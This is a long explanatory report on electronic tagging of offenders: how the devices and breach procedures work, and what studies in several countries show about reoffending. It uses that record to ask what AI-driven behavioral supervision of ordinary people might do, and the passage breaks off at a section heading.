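# What electronic monitoring of offenders predicts about AI supervision of ordinary people

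## What are electronic tagging and AI behavioral supervision?

Electronic monitoring (EM), usually called tagging, uses a device, in most cases locked to the ankle, to check from a distance where a person is or whether they have drunk alcohol. Courts impose it on people awaiting trial and as part of a sentence. Prisons release people early on condition that they wear a tag, and immigration agencies tag people whose cases are still open. A wearer may have no conviction, but nearly all wearers answer to a court or agency that can detain them.

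In AI behavioral supervision, sensors continuously monitor a person's conduct, and AI interprets the data and then prompts, warns, reports or penalizes the person. Parts of it already exist, but a system covering whole populations, including people who have committed no offense, is still a proposal, and nobody has direct evidence of what it would do. Electronic tagging is the closest practice with a long record. For four decades, institutions have used machines to check on people around the clock and have acted on the results. How far that record applies to AI supervision depends partly on how similar the two are.

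### What the devices measure

The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026) covers four types of device. The simplest is the radio-frequency tag, or curfew tag, which sends a short-range signal to a base unit in the wearer's home. The unit registers whether the tag is in range during the hours when the wearer has to be home. When the tag is out of range, it can't show where the wearer is. Courts and prisons use these tags to enforce home detention, an order to stay at home for all or part of the day.

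GPS tags record location wherever the wearer goes. Officials can use them to enforce an exclusion zone, an area the wearer may not enter, such as the streets around a victim's home. Officials can also use the tags to check that the wearer attended an appointment, or to keep a record of the wearer's movements.

Alcohol tags measure alcohol in sweat. A court in England or Wales can ban an offender from drinking for up to 120 days and use the tag to check that they comply.

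People carry the fourth type of device instead of wearing it, and confirm their identity at intervals with a biometric check. In Britain, only the immigration system uses these non-fitted devices, and only since November 2022. The American counterpart is a phone app called SmartLINK. In a letter to a member of Congress, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed the app as one of the three technologies it uses, along with telephone reporting and GPS ankle monitors. According to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of ankle monitors ignites surveillance privacy concerns*, SmartLINK combines facial recognition with geolocation. An app of this kind needs no special hardware, because most people already carry a phone with the sensors it uses.

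GPS is now the most common type of electronic monitoring in England and Wales. In March 2026, 57 percent of monitored people had a GPS device (the Ministry of Justice includes non-fitted devices in this figure), 31 percent had a curfew tag and 18 percent had an alcohol tag. The shares total more than 100 percent because some people wear two.

Each of these devices measures only a position or a chemical concentration. A GPS trail can show that a man was outside a pub at nine in the evening, but not whether he was drinking, waiting for a bus or threatening somebody.

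### One late return home

*Monitoring and Intervention* (Johnson, Tucker and Wang, 2018) gives a formal description of what a monitoring system does, with tagging as its worked example. It defines monitoring as collecting, evaluating and recording observations, so the only output is a record. Anything someone does because of that record is intervention.

They write a record as (e, χ, P, j). Here e is the thing observed, χ stands for its "characteristics" (in tagging, the conditions the court has set), P is the attribute under observation, such as being at home at certain hours, and j is the judgement on whether P holds. An intervention is a rule with two parts. The first is a trigger, tc, a yes-or-no test applied to the judgement. The second is an action, act, which changes the characteristics:

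Int((e, χ, P, j), tc → act) = (e, act(χ)) if tc(j) is true, and (e, χ) if it is false.

In words: if the judgement trips the trigger, the person's conditions or status change, and if it does not, everything stays as it was.

Suppose a man who has just left prison has a curfew from 19:00 to 07:00, the hours in the paper's example, and gets home at 22:00 on a Monday. At 19:00 the base unit in his hallway detects no tag in range and reports this to a monitoring center. The system judges the condition "at home during curfew" to be false and stores that judgement, at which point monitoring, strictly speaking, ends.

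Intervention follows, and in England and Wales it involves several parties. *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes the steps. The system generates an alert, an unchecked signal that something may be wrong. Staff at a 24-hour center run by the company Serco have to review every alert. Johnson and colleagues report that staff typically try to reach the wearer and ask for an explanation. The man's train may have broken down, for example. If the explanation does not satisfy them, the absence becomes a breach, which means that the supplier or an official has judged that the wearer failed to keep a condition of monitoring.

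Serco then has to tell the authorities. The contract counts violations in 24-hour blocks that end at 06:59, so Monday evening's absence belongs to the block ending on Tuesday morning. Serco must send a first notification by 10:00 on Tuesday. It has until noon on Wednesday, 41 hours after the curfew began, to send the "breach pack", the file of evidence that an official can act on. The limit ranges from 29 to 53 hours after a breach, depending on when it happens. The National Audit Office found that in February 2026 Serco sent the packs within 20 hours of an alert on average. A very small group of high-risk cases gets a faster service. A passive GPS tag, which stores its data and uploads it later, would add a delay before the first step.

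Because this man left prison on conditions, the probation service decides what to do. It can talk to him about keeping to the curfew, change the conditions, issue a formal warning or recall him to prison. If he were on court bail, the police would decide, and if he were an immigration case, the Home Office would. The police have no fixed deadlines, and the probation service has few. A recall would be for a technical violation, which means breaking a supervision rule without committing a crime.

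In the formal model's tagging example, e is the device. Johnson and colleagues treat offender and tag as one thing "for simplicity", and real systems have to do much the same, since they can observe only the tag. The paper's more detailed example, an alcohol monitor, shows the consequences. A court sets a limit, ε, and the monitor takes a reading at regular intervals. The system compares the highest reading in the period with the limit, allowing a margin of error, δ. A peak below ε − δ is judged "green", a peak above ε + δ is "red", and anything between is "amber". With a limit of 0.02 percent blood alcohol and a margin of 0.005, a peak of 0.018 is amber. If even one reading is missing, the judgement is "absent". The trigger fires on red, amber and absent alike, so a sober person whose monitor skipped a reading sets it off just as a drunk person does, and somebody has to work out which is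 which. Much of the record on tagging concerns how well people do this in practice.

The model simplifies by assuming that monitoring changes nothing until someone intervenes. People who wear tags know they are being monitored, and a man who leaves his friends at 18:15 to be home by 19:00 has changed his behavior without any alert. Tagging affects behavior through both this anticipation and what officials do, and either can change without the other.

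### From rewards to curfews

Johnson and colleagues sort interventions into six types: access control, permission, penalty, incentive, recommendation and social support. The curfew tag is mainly a penalty, though its inventors had incentives in mind.

In the mid-1960s the twin brothers Ralph and Robert Schwitzgebel, psychologists at Harvard who later took the surname Gable, gave portable radio transceivers to young volunteers, some of them with criminal records, and followed their movements. The brothers drew on the work of B. F. Skinner, who had shown in animal experiments that behavior followed by a reward tends to become more frequent. They planned to monitor whether a young man arrived at work or at a counseling session on time, reward him when he did, and use the two-way radio link to encourage him. Courts and prisons showed little interest in the system.

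Tagging took hold two decades later in a different form, without the two-way link or the rewards. In 1983 Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, ordered a man who had broken the terms of his probation to wear an ankle transmitter at home. Its only purpose was to reveal when he was out during his curfew. American prisons were overcrowded, and a cheap way to enforce house arrest appealed to courts in a way that a program of rewards had not.

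England and Wales adopted tagging nationally in 1999 and added GPS in 2018. On 30 June 2026, 27,847 people had monitoring equipment assigned to them, over 2,300 more than a year earlier, according to the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' October 2026 inspection report, *Electronic monitoring in practice*. The count is imprecise. It was higher in March, and Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026) attributes the fall to the removal of expired records rather than to any change in how much courts used tags. The National Audit Office points out that the March figure also included some people whose devices had been disconnected for two weeks or more. The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload* has since revised the June figure to 27,861 and gives 27,496 for the end of September. The September figure includes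 9,060 people on court bail and 4,041 on immigration bail, so nearly half of those counted wore or carried a device that was not part of a sentence or of release from one.

American numbers are larger, and they are less certain because no law requires anyone to report them nationally. The best recent count is in *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024), a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organization that opposes mass incarceration. The study collected figures from every state, over 500 counties and federal bodies, and arrived at a total of 254,700 adults in 2021, of whom about 150,700 were in the criminal system and 103,900 were under ICE. The number under ICE more than tripled within a year, which took the likely total for 2022 to nearly half a million.

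That peak has passed, at least on the immigration side. TRAC's *ICE Immigration Detention* (2026), from a data project that tracks federal enforcement, puts the number of people in ICE's alternatives to detention at 179,991 in February 2026. But ICE has shifted toward more intrusive devices. Kocher's *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (2026), which uses the agency's own data, reports that 53,192 people were on ankle monitors in July 2026, up from 20,012 at the start of the current administration. Nobody has published a newer total for the criminal and immigration systems together.

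### What AI would add

In this report, AI behavioral supervision has four parts. The first is broad sensing, which covers speech, video, messages, driving and computer work as well as location and chemical readings. The second is machine interpretation, in which AI determines what the person is doing and whether it matters. The third is nudges, which are prompts or changes in how choices appear that steer behavior without forbidding or penalizing anything. The fourth is consequences, such as a report to an employer, a lost privilege or a visit from the police.

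A system can have some of these parts without the others. A fitness watch senses, interprets and nudges, but nothing happens to an owner who ignores it. A speed camera triggers consequences with almost no interpretation. The curfew tag is similar to the speed camera. It senses one thing, a simple rule turns the reading into an alert, and a person does any interpreting. If an AI handled the case of the late return, it might be able to use the man's train ticket, his messages and the railway's delay data to settle in seconds a question that now takes a phone call and a review. It would then hold his ticket, his messages and a good deal of other information about him that curfew orders have never required.

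Tagging is edging in this direction. HM Prison and Probation Service, which oversees monitoring in England and Wales, has been developing "e-surveillance", a system that would alert wearers in near real time when they break a condition so that they can correct themselves. According to the National Audit Office, work on a prototype had paused until June 2026, and there was no date for its introduction. The Schwitzgebels might have recognized this sort of prompt, but probation staff would also learn of the breach, so a wearer who reads "you are outside your permitted area" has good reason to take it as a warning. Prompts from any AI system that can also punish would be similarly hard to take as mere nudges.

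The fullest sketch of such supervision for everyone is a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom considers what would happen if a future invention let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with easily available materials. He argues that such a civilization would almost certainly be devastated unless it could reliably stop these people in advance, and that a general ability to do so would require real-time surveillance of everyone. He imagines every citizen wearing a "freedom tag", a descendant of the ankle tag, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload continuously, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police.

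The freedom tag follows the same sequence as the late return: sensing, an automatic flag, a human reviewer, a response. It differs in how much the device takes in, who wears it, and the delay, which shrinks from days to seconds. The stakes meant to justify it differ even more. The tag is meant to prevent devastation, which Bostrom defines as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether there is an undiscovered invention that would cause this, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. He also writes that the paper's conclusions do not settle whether more surveillance would be desirable, since there are other "strongly relevant factors, not covered here" to consider. The paper deliberately leaves out most of the case against universal policing, so its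 freedom tag is not a finished proposal.

Bostrom calls his imagined system a high-tech Panopticon, and a serving minister has since used the same comparison. The Panopticon was a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells stood in a ring around a central lodge, from which an inspector could see any prisoner without being seen. The inspector couldn't watch everyone at once, but prisoners would behave as though they were always watched because they could never tell when they were. Software that can interpret every feed at once would not need to rely on that uncertainty.

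In a December 2025 interview with the former prime minister Tony Blair, Britain's home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, described the vision she had for the criminal justice system in her previous post as justice secretary. *Home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'*, in Scottish Legal News, quotes her as saying she wanted to use AI to achieve "what Jeremy Bentham tried to do with his panopticon", so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". Scottish Legal News thought she appeared to suggest extending the idea to society at large. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of Mahmood's party and a former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, told the House of Lords that she had at first assumed the quotations were fake. Lord Katz replied for the government that it had no plan for "mass surveillance of the population" and that data protection law requires police use of personal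 data to be necessary and proportionate.

The narrower reading fits her words better, because she was describing her aims in a department that runs prisons and probation. But the wider reading has some basis. In the same interview she spoke of using AI in policing to "get ahead of the criminals", and a system for finding offenders before they offend has to cover people who are not offenders.

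## When does evidence about offenders carry over to everyone else?

A system that looks for offenders before they offend would spend most of its time on people who never will. The argument for forecasting its effects from the tagging record goes like this:

1. Tagging has its effects through certain mechanisms: fear of detection, restricted movement, disrupted routine, the burden of living with the device, and the incentives of the institutions that run it.
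2. AI supervision of ordinary people would engage some of the same mechanisms.
3. A mechanism that operates in both settings has similar effects in both.
4. So AI supervision should have some of the effects of tagging.

### Testing the premises

The proposed explanations for how tagging works are plausible, but researchers have hardly tested them. The College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017), which draws on two systematic reviews, credits tags with raising the risk of detection, making undetected offending harder and giving wearers a reason to avoid certain friends. It also lists benefits that have little to do with surveillance: wearers can keep their jobs, live with their families, get treatment and stay away from other prisoners. The original studies contained too little information to test any of these explanations statistically.

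Tags also tend to be combined with other measures. Williams and Weatherburn (2025), in *Can we reduce the imprisonment rate without endangering public safety?*, describe a program for non-violent offenders in which wearers often met their supervising officers face to face and had to work or train and attend programs such as anger management. They conclude that surveillance was not the only reason the program reduced reoffending. The College of Policing did not find that tags worked differently alone than as part of a package, but it had only 17 studies and could easily have missed a real difference. A program that copies the surveillance without the officers may therefore not get the same result.

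AI supervision would create fear of detection and institutional incentives, as tagging does, but it would lack several of the ways in which tagging is supposed to help. It would raise the risk of detection, probably by far more than a tag does, because it could recognize conduct that a tag can't sense. It would also produce alerts and records, along with staff and suppliers whose work depends on them. But it would not usually confine people to their homes at night, and it would not serve as an alternative to prison for people who weren't facing a prison sentence.

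The step from a shared mechanism to a similar effect is the weakest. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, a philosophical paper on evidence-based policy, uses the phrase "extrapolation based on hope" for simply assuming that an effect will be the same in a new population. Adapted to monitoring, the paper's simplest model is:

effect of monitoring = b + g × W

Here b is the effect of monitoring by itself, W is a condition that changes the effect, such as the severity of the punishment behind it, and g is how much that condition matters. Two populations can differ in W if, for example, one faces prison and the other a written warning. They can differ in g because the same threat worries one group more. Or one may lack a causal pathway that the other has, such as the avoided prison sentence. W is the easiest of these three differences to observe, but adjusting for it helps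 only if the populations have the same g and the same causal pathways.

To find out whether offenders and ordinary people are alike in the relevant ways, researchers would have to learn so much about how ordinary people respond to AI supervision that they would no longer need the evidence from tagging. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. Howick and Aronson, who discuss the same problem in medicine, think knowledge of mechanisms can reduce it, though nothing can entirely solve it.

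One mechanism, fear of detection, has been tested almost directly in both offenders and other people. In *Deterrence Works for Criminals*, Khadjavi (2014) had 90 inmates of a German women's prison and 92 female students play a game in which each could take up to 10 tokens from an anonymous partner. Some players faced no risk of punishment, while the others had a 50 percent chance of losing whatever they took and paying a fine that rose with the amount. The risk cut the prisoners' average theft from 4.34 tokens to 3.08 (29 percent) and the students' from 6.53 to 3.67 (44 percent).

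Both groups responded in the same direction, but by different amounts. The result for prisoners is also statistically weaker (p = 0.064 on a two-sided test), and a token was worth only 20 euro cents, so the experiment provides little basis for forecasting burglary. Still, it supports a modest version of the third premise, that a shared mechanism predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

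### How the differences change a prediction

The measured effect of monitoring depends on what it is compared with. Williams and Weatherburn compared tagged offenders with similar offenders in prison, and they suspect that tagging did better partly because inmates make criminal contacts and lose work and family ties. A citizen under AI supervision would otherwise be free, so supervision would reduce their liberty without sparing them the harms of prison. We should therefore expect less benefit and more burden than for offenders who would otherwise be in prison. Defendants awaiting trial are often a closer match, because many would otherwise be at home without a device. *Use of risk assessments in pretrial supervision decision-making and associated outcomes*, a study of 1,505 such defendants, found that electronic monitoring had little impact on misconduct.

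The base rate, meaning how common the targeted conduct is in the group, matters even more. The number of people a system has to monitor to prevent one person from offending is

1 ÷ (base rate × proportional cut in offending).

In a hypothetical example, 40 percent of one group would offend without monitoring, compared with 0.5 percent of another. Monitoring that cuts offending by 20 percent would prevent one person from offending for every 12.5 people monitored in the first group (1 ÷ (0.40 × 0.20) = 12.5) and for every 1,000 in the second. Even if monitoring stopped every offense in the second group, it would have to cover 200 people for each person it kept from offending.

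Burdens don't shrink in the same way. Suppose monitoring seriously harms one person in 20 (again an invented figure), perhaps by causing them to lose a job. For each person it stops from offending, it then seriously harms fewer than one person in the first group and 50 in the second. False alarms also make up a larger share of alerts when the base rate is low.

A defender of mass supervision could correctly answer that totals matter too. Among 50 million adults, a 20 percent cut in a 0.5 percent rate would prevent 50,000 people from offending. If a crime is terrible enough, preventing it once might justify monitoring almost any number of people, and Bostrom's freedom tag rests on that idea. Monitoring so many people is much harder to justify for shoplifting or late arrival at work.

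Weaker sanctions should also reduce the effect. An AI system might only send a reminder, with no threat of detention. In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser let high school and college students steal real money from each other and found that a higher chance of detection deterred them more when the penalty was larger. Near-certain detection followed by a mild prompt may therefore achieve little. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, Block and Gerety (1995) found that prisoners responded much more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, while students responded more to severity. If the wider public resembles students, a system with high certainty and light penalties would probably deter offenders more than everyone else. Harsher penalties could restore the effect, but they would also increase the burden.

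Officials tend to tag offenders who seem unlikely to reoffend, which makes tags look good in simple comparisons with prison. A careful study can remove that bias, but it then measures the effect only on people a judge might plausibly have tagged. Offenders may also accept a tag to stay out of prison, while citizens under compulsory supervision may see no benefit in return. Both differences are reasons to expect less benefit and more resentment among ordinary people. Trials of AI supervision on volunteers would have the opposite bias, because people who sign up for prompts probably want to change.

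Offenders' tags also come off eventually, whereas AI supervision might have no end date. The median sentence in the program that Williams and Weatherburn studied was six months, and its advantage over prison appeared in the years after the sentence. The Conversation's *Tracking criminals' biodata is another step towards constant surveillance for us all* warns that prisoners and workers alike could end up in "a state of perpetual probation". The College of Policing found no sign that the length of monitoring changed its effect on crime, but it compared only the lengths that courts and prisons use. Nobody knows whether people would get used to decades of monitoring or be worn down by it, but either way each person would bear the burden for longer.

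If everyone is monitored, some effects could reverse. An anklet marks its wearer as a suspect, and that stigma may vanish if everyone wears one. But people would also have no unmonitored life to return to and no friends who could talk without being overheard. Deterrence might improve, because a tagged burglar could no longer ask an untagged friend to do the job. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* uses job training to illustrate the general point. A program that helps a few trainees may help less when everybody takes it and skilled jobs are scarce, even if the two groups of people are identical. A study that tags a few hundred people in an untagged city can't detect these effects.

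### Are offenders too different from everyone else?

Many people who wear electronic monitors are defendants awaiting trial or migrants with open cases. Critics could reject the comparison by arguing that offenders are more impulsive and less responsive to rules than other people, but the usual reply is that much of the evidence is not about convicted offenders.

Evidence from defendants awaiting trial and from migrants carries over well for the burdens of monitoring. A battery that needs charging, or a device that shows under a skirt, is no easier to live with for an innocent wearer. The evidence carries over less well for deterrence. Police have arrested the defendants and a court can jail them, so they are not representative of the public and have strong reasons to behave until the trial. Migrants may behave more like the general population, but agencies monitor them mainly to make sure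 they turn up, and they face detention or deportation if they don't. Neither group's behavior shows how someone with no case pending would react to a prompt on their phone.

The critic's picture of offenders is also doubtful. In *Exploring Inmates' Perceptions, Attitudes, and Behavior*, Chen, Cingl and colleagues (2024) surveyed 816 male prisoners in the Czech Republic and compared them with 1,254 men from the general population and 310 male students. The prisoners were less impulsive on average and gave higher, though no more accurate, estimates of the risk of arrest and imprisonment. However, the sample had a disproportionate share of men serving long sentences, and prison may have changed their answers. As expected, the prisoners distrusted the justice system more. Ordinary people might therefore trust a monitoring authority more than offenders do, at least until it wrongly accused them.

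### Where penal and workplace monitoring meet

Some surveillance technology is already used on both offenders and ordinary people. McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, searched a database of news reports on workplace surveillance and found that Veriato, a program for tracking employees' productivity, had also been used to track people on parole. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition both to monitor workers and to deter crime in its stores. McErlean and colleagues say they are not equating the two kinds of monitoring, because workers can generally escape by quitting. That difference is smaller for somebody who can't afford to lose the job. A compulsory system for the whole population would offer no way out, so in this respect it would be more like tagging offenders than monitoring employees.

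University of Amsterdam's *Imprisoned at work* (2025) summarizes an argument by Hariharan and Noorda that extreme employee monitoring can be a form of imprisonment. Noorda defines imprisonment as restricting people's physical liberty and taking away their control over how they organize their lives, so it can include electronic tagging as well as a cell. Their example is the call center company Teleperformance, where webcams scanned the rooms of people working from home. If a worker left the desk or picked up a phone, the system sent a photo to the manager.

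*Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen, Noorda and colleagues, 2025) tested a prediction of this theory with survey data from 3,089 Dutch employees. Respondents reported whether devices monitored their presence, activity, performance and compliance with procedures. Each additional item monitored was associated with a rise of 0.047 points on a five-point scale of feeling unrecognized at work. Monitoring by human supervisors showed no significant link. The device effect is small. Going from none to all four items corresponds to a rise of about 0.19 points, less than half the gap between permanent employees and temporary ones with no prospect of a permanent contract. The survey also measured recognition rather than confinement, so its results are consistent with the imprisonment theory but only weakly support it.

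For *Reading the Same Data Differently* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 26 supervised people and 12 officials in China. They describe tagging as a more intense form of everyday computing, with compulsory participation and high stakes. They warn against extending their findings carelessly, and propose comparing tags with workplace, insurance and health monitoring by how high the stakes are, how voluntary the monitoring is and who is responsible for mistakes.

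### A rule for reading the record

Effect sizes carry over poorly even from one group of offenders to another. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders*, by Belur, Thornton and colleagues, found significant reductions in reoffending for sex offenders, in European programs and where the alternative was prison, but the overall result depended on which statistical measure the original studies had used. There is therefore little reason to expect the same effect sizes among people who aren't offenders, such as schoolteachers.

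Institutional patterns depend less on who is being monitored. The Center for Effective Public Policy's *Pretrial Monitoring* (2025) points out that closer surveillance and additional rules give officials more occasions to report a violation, so recorded failures can rise even if behavior has not worsened. This can happen whether or not the monitored person is a criminal. *Measuring Everything That Moves* (1999), an essay on workplaces, predicted that monitoring there would lead to more deviance, or at least more "official labeling of it".

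Ibarra's study of GPS tagging of defendants in domestic violence cases found that officers worked differently depending on whether their agency aimed at crime control, treatment or due process. It also contrasted their casework with the ambient monitoring of whole populations. An AI system is therefore likely to repeat what institutions have done with tags only where it has similar powers and incentives. Changes in behavior are likely to carry over in direction at most, not in size.

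## Does tagging reduce offending, and compared with what?

The best evidence on tagging and reoffending comes from places where something close to chance decided who was tagged, which avoids the bias that arises when officials pick low-risk people for tags. In most of those places, the people who were not tagged went to prison.

### Tags in place of prison

In the Province of Buenos Aires, Argentina, a lottery decided which judge was on duty in each district for a week or two at a time, and that judge took the case of everyone arrested in that period. Some judges regularly let defendants await trial at home with an ankle tag, while others never did. Of two men facing the same robbery charge, one could spend the following year at home and the other in jail because different judges were on duty when they were arrested.

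Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013), in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, used this lottery to estimate the effect of the tag. In its simplest form the calculation is

effect of a tag = difference in rearrest rates between two judges' defendants ÷ difference in the share of defendants they tag.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge tags 30 of 100 defendants and a strict judge tags 10 of another 100. Police later rearrest 47 of the lenient judge's defendants and 50 of the strict judge's. The lenient judge's group had 20 more tags and three fewer rearrests, so each extra tag cut the chance of rearrest by an average of 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points. This method assumes that judges affect rearrest only through their decision about the tag. It measures the effect only for defendants whom some judges would tag and others would not.

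The sample contained 386 men who had come off tags and 23,976 who had left prison between 1998 and 2007. All were under 40, and none had received a final sentence. Of the tagged men, 58 percent were accused of aggravated robbery and nearly 8 percent of homicide. Tagging men instead of imprisoning them lowered rearrest by 11 to 16 percentage points, about half the baseline rate.

Williams and Weatherburn (2019), in *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, applied the same method in Sydney, where court administrators rotate magistrates among courtrooms for practical reasons such as caseload. They studied cases from 2000 to 2007 in the intensive program described earlier, which took non-violent offenders with sentences of up to 18 months. Serving the sentence on a tag instead of in prison cut reoffending within 24 months in the community from 58 percent to 42 percent. Among offenders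 under 30, it fell from 64 percent to 21 percent. The advantage lasted five years for the whole group and eight years for the under-30s. A 43-point fall would be extraordinary for any penal measure, and this method is less precise for subgroups, so the 16-point fall for the whole group is safer to rely on.

French courts introduced tags at different times, and Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey (2016) compared offenders whose local court already had them with offenders whose court did not. They found that tagging cut reoffending within five years by about 10 percent, according to *The Effects of Electronic Monitoring on Offenders and their Families* (Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami, 2024).

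The main subject of that paper is Sweden. In 1997 the country turned a small local pilot into a national scheme, which let people with prison sentences of up to three months ask to serve them at home on a tag. Grenet and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the reform = change for people with short sentences − change for people with longer ones.

Offenders with longer sentences, of four to twelve months, did not qualify for the scheme. Anything else that changed in Sweden around 1997, such as the job market or policing, should have affected both groups, so it cancels out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. This works only if the two groups' outcomes would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Their imprisonment rates had followed parallel trends in the years before it.

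The reform cut rearrest within three years by 4.7 percent and reconviction by 2.2 percent. These figures are averages over everyone with a short sentence, and the reform lowered the share who went to prison by only 30 percentage points, so they aren't directly comparable with the much larger Argentine figures. If the whole effect came from the people who avoided prison because of the reform, and they were otherwise typical, rearrest among them fell by around 16 percent (4.7 ÷ 0.30).

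The effects on work were larger. The chance of having a job within three years rose by 13.1 percent and average earnings by 22.1 percent. The offenders' children were 3.5 percent more likely to complete compulsory school, and at age 25 they earned 25.3 percent more. The researchers found no significant effect on the other parent or on whether couples separated. The effect on children's earnings is surprisingly large for a parent's sentence of at most three months, and other studies need to confirm it before anyone bases policy on it.

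Al Weswasi and Bäckman (2025), in *The Effects of Replacing Incarceration with Electronic Monitoring*, studied a Swedish reform that opened the same choice to people with sentences of up to six months. They again compared changes between groups, but over a much longer period. After ten years, the reform had reduced reconviction and reimprisonment, and it had a lasting effect in keeping people in work, education or training. It made no difference to overall mortality or suicide.

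### The tag, or the prison sentence it replaced?

All these studies found better outcomes with tagging than with prison, but since they all compare it with prison, they can't show how much good tagging would do by itself. Most of the gain probably comes from staying out of prison. The best evidence for this is that in both Swedish studies, the effects were strongest among people who already had ties to the labor market. Tagging can't find anyone a job, but it can let people keep working when prison would have stopped them, and it spares them a gap in their work history that a later employer might ask about.

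Grenet and colleagues also tested the common idea that prisons are schools of crime. If prison did harm mainly by teaching crime, tagging should have reduced offenses that take some skill, such as theft and drug dealing. They found no significant change in those, but more spontaneous offenses, such as assault and drunk driving, fell. Buenos Aires may have been different. Its prisons were more than 30 percent over capacity, and international organizations documented at least one case of detention in a container with no ventilation or sanitation. The tag there came without therapy, training or drug treatment, so the large Argentine effect can't be due to any of these. It could well be due to the men spending less time in prison, although about 60 percent of them had spent some time there before they got a tag, and for them it shortened the stay instead of replacing it.

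If tags work mainly by keeping people out of prison altogether, they should help less with early release, since most prisoners have already lost their jobs by then. Another Swedish reform let prisoners serving 6 to 17 months apply to spend the last part of their sentence at home on a tag. Al Weswasi's *Early Prison Release with Electronic Monitoring* compared people sentenced just before and just after the change, who should have been alike in everything except this option. On average, the option had no clear effect on reoffending or work, which fits this view. It did help some groups, including people who had been in prison before, who were less likely to go back. But Williams and Weatherburn cite a study by Marie (2009) of early release in England and Wales that did find less reoffending.

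The clearest way to isolate the tag's effect is to give two groups the same curfew and tag only one of them, chosen at random. A 1997 review by MacKenzie covered two such trials, and neither found a significant effect. In *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*, a study for Britain's Ministry of Justice, Brunton-Smith (2025) urges caution about these results because the participants were low-risk, which left little offending to prevent, and because a tag may make offenses more likely to be detected. The trials are therefore weak evidence that tagging has no effect, but no study with this design has produced strong evidence of an effect either.

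### Tags in place of release

Judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, could release defendants, tag them or keep them in jail, so researchers can compare tagging with both alternatives in the same court. Rivera (2022), in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, studied 51,348 felony cases there from July 2013 to December 2015. One judge sat in the central bond court each day. Seven judges heard nearly all the cases, and they differed in how readily they used tags. The radio-frequency tags enforced house arrest, with exceptions agreed in advance for activities such as work or school.

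Compared with jail, tagging made defendants 4.9 percentage points less likely to be sentenced to incarceration, and there was some sign that it led to less costly crime afterwards. Before trial, though, tagged defendants were 16 points more likely than jailed ones to face a new case and 7 points more likely to miss a court date, since people in jail have little opportunity to commit new offences or miss court. The studies of reoffending after prison mostly leave out this difference because they start counting once people are back in the community.

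Compared with release, tagging reduced missed court dates by 5.5 percentage points, or 45 percent. It also made a new case before trial 7.1 points more likely. Charges for breaking bond conditions or for "escape" became 4 points more likely, and low-level charges, such as drug offenses, became 3.5 points more likely. Serious charges rose by 1.6 points, but that increase could be due to chance.

It would be a mistake to conclude that tags cause crime, because arrests depend on detection as well as on behavior. Rivera writes this as

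a = c × p,

where a is arrests, c is crimes committed and p is the probability that a crime leads to an arrest. Suppose a tag doubles p, and the wearer responds by committing a quarter fewer crimes. Arrests then rise by half (0.75 × 2 = 1.5) even though crime has fallen. In this example they would go down only if the wearer cut his offending by more than half.

The paper also uses a second method, which covers a wider range of defendants than those on whom the judges disagreed. With this method, it finds that low-level charges fall slightly for most defendants instead of rising, and it still finds no effect on serious charges. The finding on low-level charges is therefore not firm, because its direction depends on the method. Still, Rivera finds evidence that defendants cut back on low-level crime when detection becomes more likely but change their behavior much less for serious crime, which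 would explain both sets of results.

Rivera estimates an upper limit on the crime that tagging prevents by assuming that every crime committed by a tagged defendant is detected, but only half of the crime, weighted by its cost to society, committed by defendants released without a tag. These assumptions are very generous to tagging, yet they imply that it prevents less than $10,000 worth of crime per defendant, and the data can't rule out an effect of zero. Tagging also cost about $15 a day to run in 2021 and led to new punishments. Of the new cases that included a violation charge, 55 percent involved no low-level or serious crime. Rivera concludes that tagging is an adequate substitute for jail in most cases, but that it is unclear whether it prevents enough costly crime to justify using it on people who could be released without a tag.

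The case for tagging is weaker for lower-risk defendants. Missed court dates fell most among defendants whom judges were most reluctant to release, and least among those they would readily have released. A later version of the paper extends the data to May 2017, and its supplemental appendix (Rivera, 2025) adds people facing lesser charges, mostly misdemeanors. With them included, tagging looks costlier compared with release, although the calculation doesn't adjust for other differences between these defendants and the rest.

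Even the best result, on court attendance, may have little to do with surveillance. Rivera notes that it is consistent with a reminder effect, and cites research by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) in which text messages greatly reduced missed court dates. A defendant wearing an ankle device is unlikely to forget his pending case, but a text message could also remind him, without house arrest.

Studies outside Cook County have also found little benefit from tagging people instead of releasing them untagged. The study of 1,505 pretrial defendants mentioned earlier found little impact on misconduct. In Georgia, according to Di Tella and Schargrodsky, officials put tags on violent offenders who would otherwise have been released without one, and researchers found no difference in reoffending between tagged and untagged offenders. This result may understate the effect of tagging, since officials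 probably picked the most dangerous people for extra supervision. If so, tagging reduced their reoffending to the level of the untagged group.

### More favorable results from England and Wales

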